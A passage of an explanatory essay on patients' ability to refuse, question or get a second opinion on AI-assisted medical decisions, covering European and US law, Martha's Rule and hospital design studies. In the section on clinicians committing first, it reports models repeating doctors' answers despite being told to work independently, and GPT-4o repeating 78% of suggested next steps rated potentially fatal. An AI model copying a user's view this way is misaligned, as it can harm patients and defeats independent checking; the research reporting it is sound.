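Patients may also not know which uses of AI there are to refuse. They can decline to talk to a chatbot, but a risk score may appear as soon as the doctor opens their record. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that the clinician first find out what the patient objects to. Someone who says "no AI" may object only to a company receiving her records. The clinician should then say where an LLM makes a real difference to her care, work out which uses are avoidable and explain the consequences of avoiding them, such as a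 slower review. Under these recommendations, hospitals wouldn't have to run a complete second service without AI. This process is probably the most that a patient can get in a hospital with AI in most of its software, and it is much less than a right to refuse.

Ploug and Holm themselves think refusal protects patients poorly. A patient who refuses leaves a faulty system uncorrected and gives up whatever benefit it offers. As AI gets better, patients also have more reason to accept it, so fewer are likely to use their right to refuse.

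### The case for a second opinion

Ploug and Holm prefer a right to a second opinion because it lets patients benefit from AI and still have its output checked for mistakes. They argue that people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm, and that AI will inevitably harm some patients, however strictly governments regulate it. Regulators can reduce the average risk, but they can't review individual cases, such as an AI's reading of one patient's X-ray.

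The claim that there are no compelling reasons against a right to a second opinion is the most doubtful part of the argument. Under the proposal, the health system would provide second opinions, but it is left open who should pay and which decisions the right would cover. If every patient with a clear scan asked for another reading, the hospital would lose the time the software saved. A right that depends on asking may also mostly help people who are confident enough to ask.

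Another difficulty is that second opinions take time, because another doctor needs to read the notes and perhaps examine the patient. Patients therefore normally seek them about treatment that isn't urgent. But automation bias is more likely under time pressure, so the patients who most need a second opinion may be emergency patients, who have the least chance of getting one. Ploug and Holm recognise this and say that urgent care would need a different arrangement.

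Doctors also make mistakes, so it isn't obvious why the right to a second opinion should apply only when AI is involved. One reason is that a fixed model repeats its errors. Ploug and Holm point to another, automation bias, which weakens the doctor's own check. They add that if doctors lose skill through using AI, the case for extending the right to any diagnosis gets stronger. A general right would also be simpler to use, because patients wouldn't first have to prove that AI had influenced the doctor.

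### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter for health data. Someone who consented can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

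Most medical decisions seem to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician makes or at least signs them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* adds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether doctors must disclose every use of AI.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it less certain that a human signature takes a decision outside Article 22, although both concern credit. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation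 of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. This is close to Ploug and Holm's requirement that patients learn what would prompt a new decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

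The closest medical parallel would be an EU pharmacist who refused to dispense a drug because of an outside company's risk score, as American pharmacists may do with NarxCare. The pharmacist couldn't explain the score, and the refusal could leave someone in severe pain. A radiologist who uses software to help read a scan is a much weaker parallel, because the radiologist examines the same image and has a professional duty to judge the individual case. The doctor who signs thirty discharge recommendations without opening a file falls between them. A court might well find that this doctor drew strongly on the software, but the two rulings don't settle the question.

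The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to automated decisions, so it may not apply when a doctor exercises real judgment. The patient may then have no right under the rules on automated decisions to learn how the software contributed.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or override its output. This should make a review more likely to succeed, but it doesn't give a patient the right to one. Article 86 gives individuals the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but only for a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, which covers medical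 devices, so Daniel probably couldn't use Article 86 to ask about his X-ray.

Most of the requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements but depends on their definition of high-risk AI, so it is debatable whether patients can use it yet.

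### Laws that require disclosure

Some laws aim more narrowly to make sure that patients know about the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes two of the European laws, and several American states have their own.

| Law | In force since | What the patient must learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | That a practitioner used AI for diagnosis | Doesn't say when or how to tell the patient |
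| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | That generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information, and how to reach a person | Exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, later amended | That they are dealing with generative AI, in high-risk exchanges such as medical advice | Doesn't cover software in the background |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | October 2025 | That AI is used in their care | Doesn't require a review |
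| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | That they are interacting directly with AI | Doesn't cover software that only the doctor sees |

California law lets doctors leave out the AI notice if they read an AI-written message before sending it, on the assumption that the review makes the message the doctor's own. Texas law requires practitioners both to review records made with AI and to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. The Texas approach is better for patients who want to contest a decision, because they can't tell how carefully a doctor read something. But a general notice in the waiting room might satisfy the Texas law, and it wouldn't tell Daniel that no radiologist had seen his X-ray.

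None of these provisions entitles patients to refuse the AI or to have somebody check its result.

### What patients have done in court

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, looked at what happened to patients who tried to challenge AI. They searched three databases for US lawsuits and reports of harm in which AI had affected work that physicians normally do. They found 19 reports of harm and 12 lawsuit entries, which covered 10 separate cases because two lawsuits appeared twice.

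Four of the 10 lawsuits were against state governments that had used algorithms to allocate benefits, and four were against insurers. None of the lawsuits or reported harms involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI. When tools for physicians worked badly, their makers mostly withdrew them after complaints. Patients whose insurer or state used a harmful tool had no such influence and went to court. Courts often stopped the states' tools fairly quickly, but companies kept using theirs for longer.

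Mansi and Riedl conclude that explaining AI to doctors isn't enough to protect patients, because much of the harm comes from organisations outside the consultation. They want those organisations to share legal liability, and they want patients' lawyers to be able to see how other people have contested the same system.

Mansi and Riedl also say that patients had no option but to sue, which goes further than their evidence. Litigation databases record only lawsuits, so a patient who persuaded a hospital to correct a mistake would not appear in them. Mansi and Riedl acknowledge that their cases aren't representative. The lack of claims against physicians is ambiguous, because patients may not have known that AI contributed, or their lawyers may have filed ordinary malpractice claims without mentioning it.

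### Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule, which was not designed for AI, gives patients in English hospitals a kind of review that does not require a lawyer. Patients, relatives and staff can call for a rapid review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are better or worse. Its name comes from Martha Mills, a 13-year-old girl who got sepsis while in hospital and died in 2021. Her family had repeatedly warned that she was getting worse, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

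People made 19,177 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). July's total of 1,678 was the highest for any month, but it averaged only about eight calls at each of 221 hospital sites, or one every four days. This is some evidence that a right to a review need not overwhelm a hospital, at least when it covers only urgent concerns.

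Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) reports that families and carers made 72% of the calls under Martha's Rule. Of all the calls, 5,660 concerned acute deterioration. These led to 749 transfers to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 other changes in treatment, so about 61% of them changed the patient's care. The figures don't show how many of those patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later without a call. The law firm stresses that the scheme is not a general second-opinion service and doesn't entitle anyone to a particular test or treatment.

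Hospitals calculate early warning scores from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. These scores aren't AI, but like risk scores, they can leave out what a patient or relative has noticed. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers 2,255 calls about deterioration for which staff had already recorded an early warning score. In 1,816 of them (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, but 1,248 of those calls still led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

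People mostly need to call when the score is low, because staff usually respond when it is high. The 81% figure therefore doesn't mean that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients. NHS England advises against using the figures to compare the two methods. The figures do show that more than a thousand calls changed a patient's care when the score alone would not have prompted a review.

An early evaluation at three hospitals found that patients, families and staff felt the scheme gave them a stronger voice, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper. It also found that hospitals needed to make more people aware of the scheme, tell callers more about what happened afterwards and make it easier to use for people who struggle to speak up. The government extended the scheme to maternity and neonatal care in June 2026, and A&E departments are due to have it by March 2028.

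### When a right is usable

Disclosure matters most when an AI result is reassuring. Daniel can't see inside his chest, and the letter gives him a reason to stop worrying about his cough. Martha's parents, by contrast, could see that she was getting worse, and a family in that position can ask for help without knowing whether software influenced the doctors. Disclosure must also be specific enough to act on. If Daniel's letter said that software had read his X-ray and no radiologist had, he would know to ask for a radiologist to read it.

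The reviewer must also be able to reach a different result. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* says clinicians need enough information to understand the AI's output and the power to reverse its consequences. Under Martha's Rule, the reviewer comes from a different team. The radiologist should look at Daniel's X-ray before seeing that the software cleared it, and should know about the blood.

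A review can reach the right decision too late to help, as when a patient wins an insurance appeal after going home without care. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), which covers AI in general, recommends impartial reviews with published timelines. In medicine, the deadline should depend on what could happen to the patient during the wait. Someone who may have sepsis needs a review within hours, while Daniel could probably wait a few days but not six months.

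Abiri also wants remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Suppose the software misses a tumour on Daniel's X-ray because he was sitting down, and a radiologist finds it. The hospital should then recheck the X-rays it took of other people in wheelchairs, most of whom will never have asked for a review.

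## Designs that leave the decision with patients and clinicians

Hospitals and software makers can arrange the work so that the patient's report and the clinician's judgment influence a decision from the start, instead of relying only on a later review to correct it.

### What "a tool, not a substitute" requires

Professional bodies broadly agree that AI should support doctors, not replace them. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization says humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The World Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for much the same reason, and says in its 2025 statement on AI that a physician should keep the final say. Doctors' organisations are still working out what this means in daily practice. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, is background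 reading for a meeting on how to define the physician's role.

A hospital can satisfy these principles on paper without changing anything. For example, a doctor who signs thirty discharge recommendations without reading them still formally has the final say on each one. For AI to be a tool in practice, someone has to obtain the patient's account and the clinician's judgment. Both must then feed into the decision separately from the AI output and be able to change that decision.

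### The clinician commits first

In the simplest design, the clinician records a diagnosis or plan before the software shows its own. This is mainly because doctors who see a wrong suggestion first often adopt it, as radiologists did in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews. The record also gives the hospital evidence that the doctor made their own judgment.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a Stanford-led study in *npj Digital Medicine*, is the most direct test of whether the doctor or the AI should answer first. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working alongside a doctor. The team randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first,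 pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and could then revise them.

| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before they saw the AI's answer | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI whether it went first or they did. The 3-point advantage of putting the AI first could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. That result counts against asking the clinician first. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and it used written cases, so it doesn't establish which order is better.

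Some of the disadvantage may have come from the AI rather than the doctors. When doctors answered first, the AI read their answers before giving its own and tended to repeat them, even though it was told to work independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. The trial therefore didn't compare the AI-first design with one that produced two independent opinions.

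Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how far a doctor's mistake can spread this way. They gave models 61 published cases, with or without a doctor's view that left out the correct diagnosis. The misleading view reduced how often the models listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-4o the drop was 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the doctor's suggested next steps that expert raters thought could be fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

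Newer models may be less swayed by a doctor's view, but software makers needn't rely on that. They could store the doctor's view where the model can't read it until the model has given its own. Sharing it afterwards still makes sense, since a good doctor's view improved every model's list of diagnoses, though partly because the models copied the correct diagnosis from it. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model the doctor was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tried.

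Doctors who record their own view before seeing an AI's answer may not hold to it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who committed to a view first then moved strongly towards the AI's answer, while those who used the AI throughout stayed more independent. Supporters of recording a view first would expect the opposite. However, the two groups had only five and six doctors, and moving towards the AI's answer is sensible when it is right.

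Doctors who write their own plan before seeing an AI's advice can be selective about what they accept. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes nine primary care doctors who worked in this order. After they read the advice, their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and from 30.2% to 60.4% on specialist cases, but one doctor rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a confirming test. No group saw the AI's advice first, so the study can't show whether the order mattered.

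Patients' trust seems to depend on whether the doctor examines the image before seeing the AI's output. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked German adults to imagine visits to an eye doctor. People trusted the decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the image. In the second experiment, with 570 people, this difference disappeared if the doctor had examined the image first. The participants weren't real patients, and their stated willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly.

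Psychologists call this design a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, habitual thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the versions that reduce overreliance most are often the ones that frustrate users most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing functions can even make automation bias worse. A doctor who has to type a diagnosis forty times a day may start entering anything just to reach the next screen.

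Current evidence does not clearly show that asking the clinician first produces more accurate decisions. The better argument for doing so is that it preserves a separate judgment that others can later compare with the AI's. For some tasks, the AI's errors are another reason. In Time, a Duke University team described testing a tool that finds swelling and tiny bleeds on the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The tool helped expert radiologists but often flagged harmless blurs as dangerous, so the team advises radiologists to read the scan carefully before consulting the tool.

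### Records that lead back to the patient

A separate judgment helps little if the doctor and the AI both start from a faulty note. A traceable note links each statement to the patient's words in the transcript, marks where the software's output is uncertain, and lets the patient correct it before anyone else relies on it.

Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco described one such signal to Medical Economics. The note would show green where the system is certain, and yellow where it could not make out a word or found a contradiction. A tired doctor with limited time could then focus on the yellow passages. This would be useful at hospital systems like Wachter's, which has no technical check that doctors read notes before signing them. Software could record whether the doctor opened each yellow passage, though a doctor could open one without reading it.

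Clinicians may come to treat green as a sign that they don't need to check the text. A scribe that drops the "null" from "null demyelination" may still rate the result as highly certain. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but worsened them when the AI signalled high certainty. Colours also would not restore everything clinicians lose when they stop writing notes themselves. Wachter recalls that typing would remind him, mid-sentence, of a question he had forgotten to ask.

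Links to sources can mislead in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions, then revise their answers after seeing a response with sources from an AI running on Llama 4 Scout. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did.

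The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that looked well supported may simply have been harder to reject. The sources were textbooks, guidelines and case reports, not patients' words, but a note could fail in the same way. If it recorded a patient's guess about the cause as a finding, a link to the patient's words would make the finding look well founded.

Links from the note to the transcript don't reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link. To catch omissions, the software would have to highlight the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use. Patients are also well placed to catch them, because they know what they were trying to say. Google's AMIE chatbot already invites patients to make such corrections.

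No one seems to have run a trial in which patients correct AI-written notes before the notes are reused, so nobody knows how many errors patients would catch. Some patients will be too ill to read a draft or will struggle with its language. Others may want to remove accurate information, such as how much they drink. Keeping a patient's correction next to the clinician's finding, with both names attached, would be safer than letting either overwrite the other.

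### Showing more than one interpretation

When an AI system gives a single recommendation, the doctor is left to accept or refuse it. Some researchers instead build systems that present competing interpretations and the evidence for each.

*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a system for psychiatrists, who often see a patient only every few weeks. It uses short questionnaires and phone and sensor data on behavior such as sleep and movement. Four LLM agents assess the same record for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems, without seeing each other's assessments. Another agent combines the results, and the four can object to its summary for up to three rounds. The clinician sees the main findings first and can open the disagreements. If the data show that a patient has stopped going out but not why, CHORAL leaves that as a question for the clinician to ask, which keeps a place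 for the patient's self-report.

Twenty-two psychiatrists and trainees each reviewed four cases, two with CHORAL and two with a single agent that assessed the same data in one step. They then rated both systems from 1 to 7.

| What clinicians rated | Single agent | CHORAL | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
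| Finding grounds to challenge the assessment | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Evidence that supports the clinical appraisal | 4.75 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Tracing the assessment to its evidence | 5.20 | 5.55 | No |
| Usefulness given the patient's recent changes | 4.75 | 5.07 | No |
| Prioritising concerns | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 | No |

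Clinicians' ratings suggest that CHORAL helped them disagree with it more than it helped them decide what to do next. One said that a disagreement gave them "something concrete to challenge". In tests on college students' data, only 29% of its warnings that someone would get worse were correct, so clinicians had reason to challenge it. But the ratings record what clinicians felt, and the study didn't test whether they caught more of its mistakes.

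Visible debate can also reassure people who don't read all of it. One clinician would probably not follow every exchange, but felt more comfortable knowing that the agents had checked the answer "from several angles". All the agents ran on the same model, so Koh and colleagues warn against treating agreement between them as independent confirmation. Clinicians also thought the full deliberation was too much to read during a visit, and preferred to read it beforehand.

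Sivaraman and colleagues tried giving doctors smaller pieces of information in intensive care. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training talked through four real sepsis cases, three with an AI display and one without. The displays combined eight types of cue, such as what was unusual about the patient, how often other clinicians had chosen a treatment, and whether outcomes differed between treatments. One cue flagged a patient's old heart valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further signs and decided her heart could cope with more fluid. When the data showed no clear difference between treatments, some doctors felt freer to follow their usual practice.

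Displaying information can influence a doctor's decision even when the display recommends nothing. In one case, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, considered giving them, and nine chose to. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The mention may have been a useful reminder or an unhelpful push, but the study could not establish which, because nobody treated the patients based on these decisions. Doctors also sometimes abandoned a plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it.

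Whoever decides which alternatives to display therefore has considerable influence. None of the eight cues concerned what the patient wanted. A screen can show several treatments, with reasons for and against each, but omit the reason that matters most to the patient.

### What the hospital has to provide

These designs all take time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who followed the instructions and answered first spent 92 seconds longer per case than those who saw the AI first, which adds up to about half an hour over 20 cases. But cutting that time is risky. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make its effects worse.

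Overriding the AI also has to be as easy as following it, so a hospital could ask for a one-line reason in both cases. It could promise not to punish staff for overriding the AI. NaviHealth allegedly disciplined employees whose decisions strayed from its algorithm's projections.

Published figures would let outsiders check whether decisions stay with patients and clinicians. An override rate, the share of AI recommendations that clinicians reject, shows how often they disagree with the AI, but not whether they were right to. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors switched to the correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept the correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. A hospital that records doctors' first views could publish the same two percentages for cases where the diagnosis later became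 clear. It could also publish a reversal rate, the share of decisions that reviewers overturn, as long as reviewers check a random sample and not only the cases that patients contest.

Patients can help decide what these safeguards should be. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel of 31 people, including four patients, a carer and a parent. The panel wanted more transparency as the stakes rose from giving information to recommending treatment. It considered human review of automated decisions the most critical requirement, with 84% support. A short technical briefing on methods for explaining AI output barely changed what the panel asked for. The panel accepted 79 of 151 proposed measures without changes.

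The panel members were volunteers, and only a small minority were patients or carers, so the percentages are weak evidence about patients in general. Other hospitals could copy the procedure, which lets patients reject a proposed measure or send it back for more work. The World Health Organization's guidance similarly recommends that patients and clinicians evaluate AI during development and use, and that people supervise it at set points. These are more specific steps for a hospital to take than promising that a doctor has the final say.

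### One patient from history to second opinion

The safeguards depend on one another. In an invented example, Nora, a 70-year-old former smoker, tells her GP that her legs ache and go numb when she walks, and that leaning on a shopping trolley helps but standing still doesn't. The AI scribe drafts "leg pain on walking, relieved by rest". Relief from standing still would suggest narrowed arteries, while relief from leaning forward suggests a narrowed spinal canal. Nora reads and corrects the draft before she goes home.

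Meanwhile, the GP has recorded an initial view that Nora has narrowed arteries, because she smoked. The diagnostic software reads the corrected note but not the GP's view, and ranks a spinal problem as most likely. The disagreement prompts the GP to feel the pulses in Nora's feet, which are strong, and a scan later shows a narrowed spinal canal. If Nora hadn't corrected the note, the software would probably have agreed with the GP. Both would then have been wrong for the same reason, and recording the GP's view first would have made no difference.

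For the plan, the software lists surgery and a course of exercises, with reasons for and against each, and prompts the GP to ask what Nora can't give up. She misses the allotment, but she cares for her husband and can't spend weeks recovering from an operation, so she chooses the exercises. Software that ranked the options by expected walking distance might have put surgery first.

A year later Nora can barely walk to the end of her road. A surgeon recommends an operation, and Nora asks for a second opinion. The second surgeon takes her history again and looks at the scan before reading the first surgeon's letter or the software's report. The second surgeon may well agree, but the agreement will be stronger evidence because it was reached independently. An independent opinion also depends on the hospital, which has to allow time for a full appointment and let the surgeon disagree with the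 software without a penalty.

### When the AI does better alone

All these designs assume that a person's judgment is worth keeping. If AI alone is more accurate, insisting on human judgment could lead to avoidable deaths. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that combining a person with AI is worthwhile only if the pair does better than either alone. They reanalysed data from six clinical settings and found that, in all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

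*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with several AI systems on 150 primary care cases. Doctors' diagnoses were rated poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. If those rates held in a clinic, Opus would make about 160 fewer poor diagnoses per 1,000 patients than doctors would, so leaving the decision with doctors could harm some patients.

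One reply is that such tests usually supply the facts of the case, while in practice someone has to get them from the patient. In Bean and colleagues' trial, models that did well when given the full scenario were much less helpful to people who had to describe it themselves. This is a good reason to protect the patient's report but a weaker one to require a doctor's judgment, since AMIE took useful histories in Boston, although a doctor was watching.

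The case for keeping a person involved is stronger for treatment plans. An AI could estimate better than any surgeon how far a patient would walk after an operation and still not know whether she thinks that is worth weeks away from her husband. Asking her takes a few minutes, doesn't make the estimate less accurate, and can prevent a treatment she doesn't want.

The case for leaving the decision with patients and clinicians is much less convincing when the question is purely factual, such as whether a scan shows a cancer, because the patient's wishes have no bearing on the answer. Doctors do catch some of the AI's mistakes, but they also reject some of its correct answers, and in Khosravi and Huo's six settings the overall result was worse than if the AI's answers had been left unchanged. A hospital could let doctors add to the AI's findings but not dismiss any without a colleague's agreement.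 That would catch some of the cancers that doctors now dismiss, but it would also mean more tests for people whose scans show only a harmless blur.

A hospital can't tell from its ordinary results whether its doctors improve on the AI, because it sees only what doctors and AI achieve together. Khosravi and Huo propose repeating a sample of cases with the doctor alone and with the AI alone, and including more of the cases where those separate results are hard to predict. Whether doctors improve on the AI may depend on the task, such as reading a mammogram or diagnosing a rash. The hospital could then require a doctor's agreement only for the tasks where that agreement helps.
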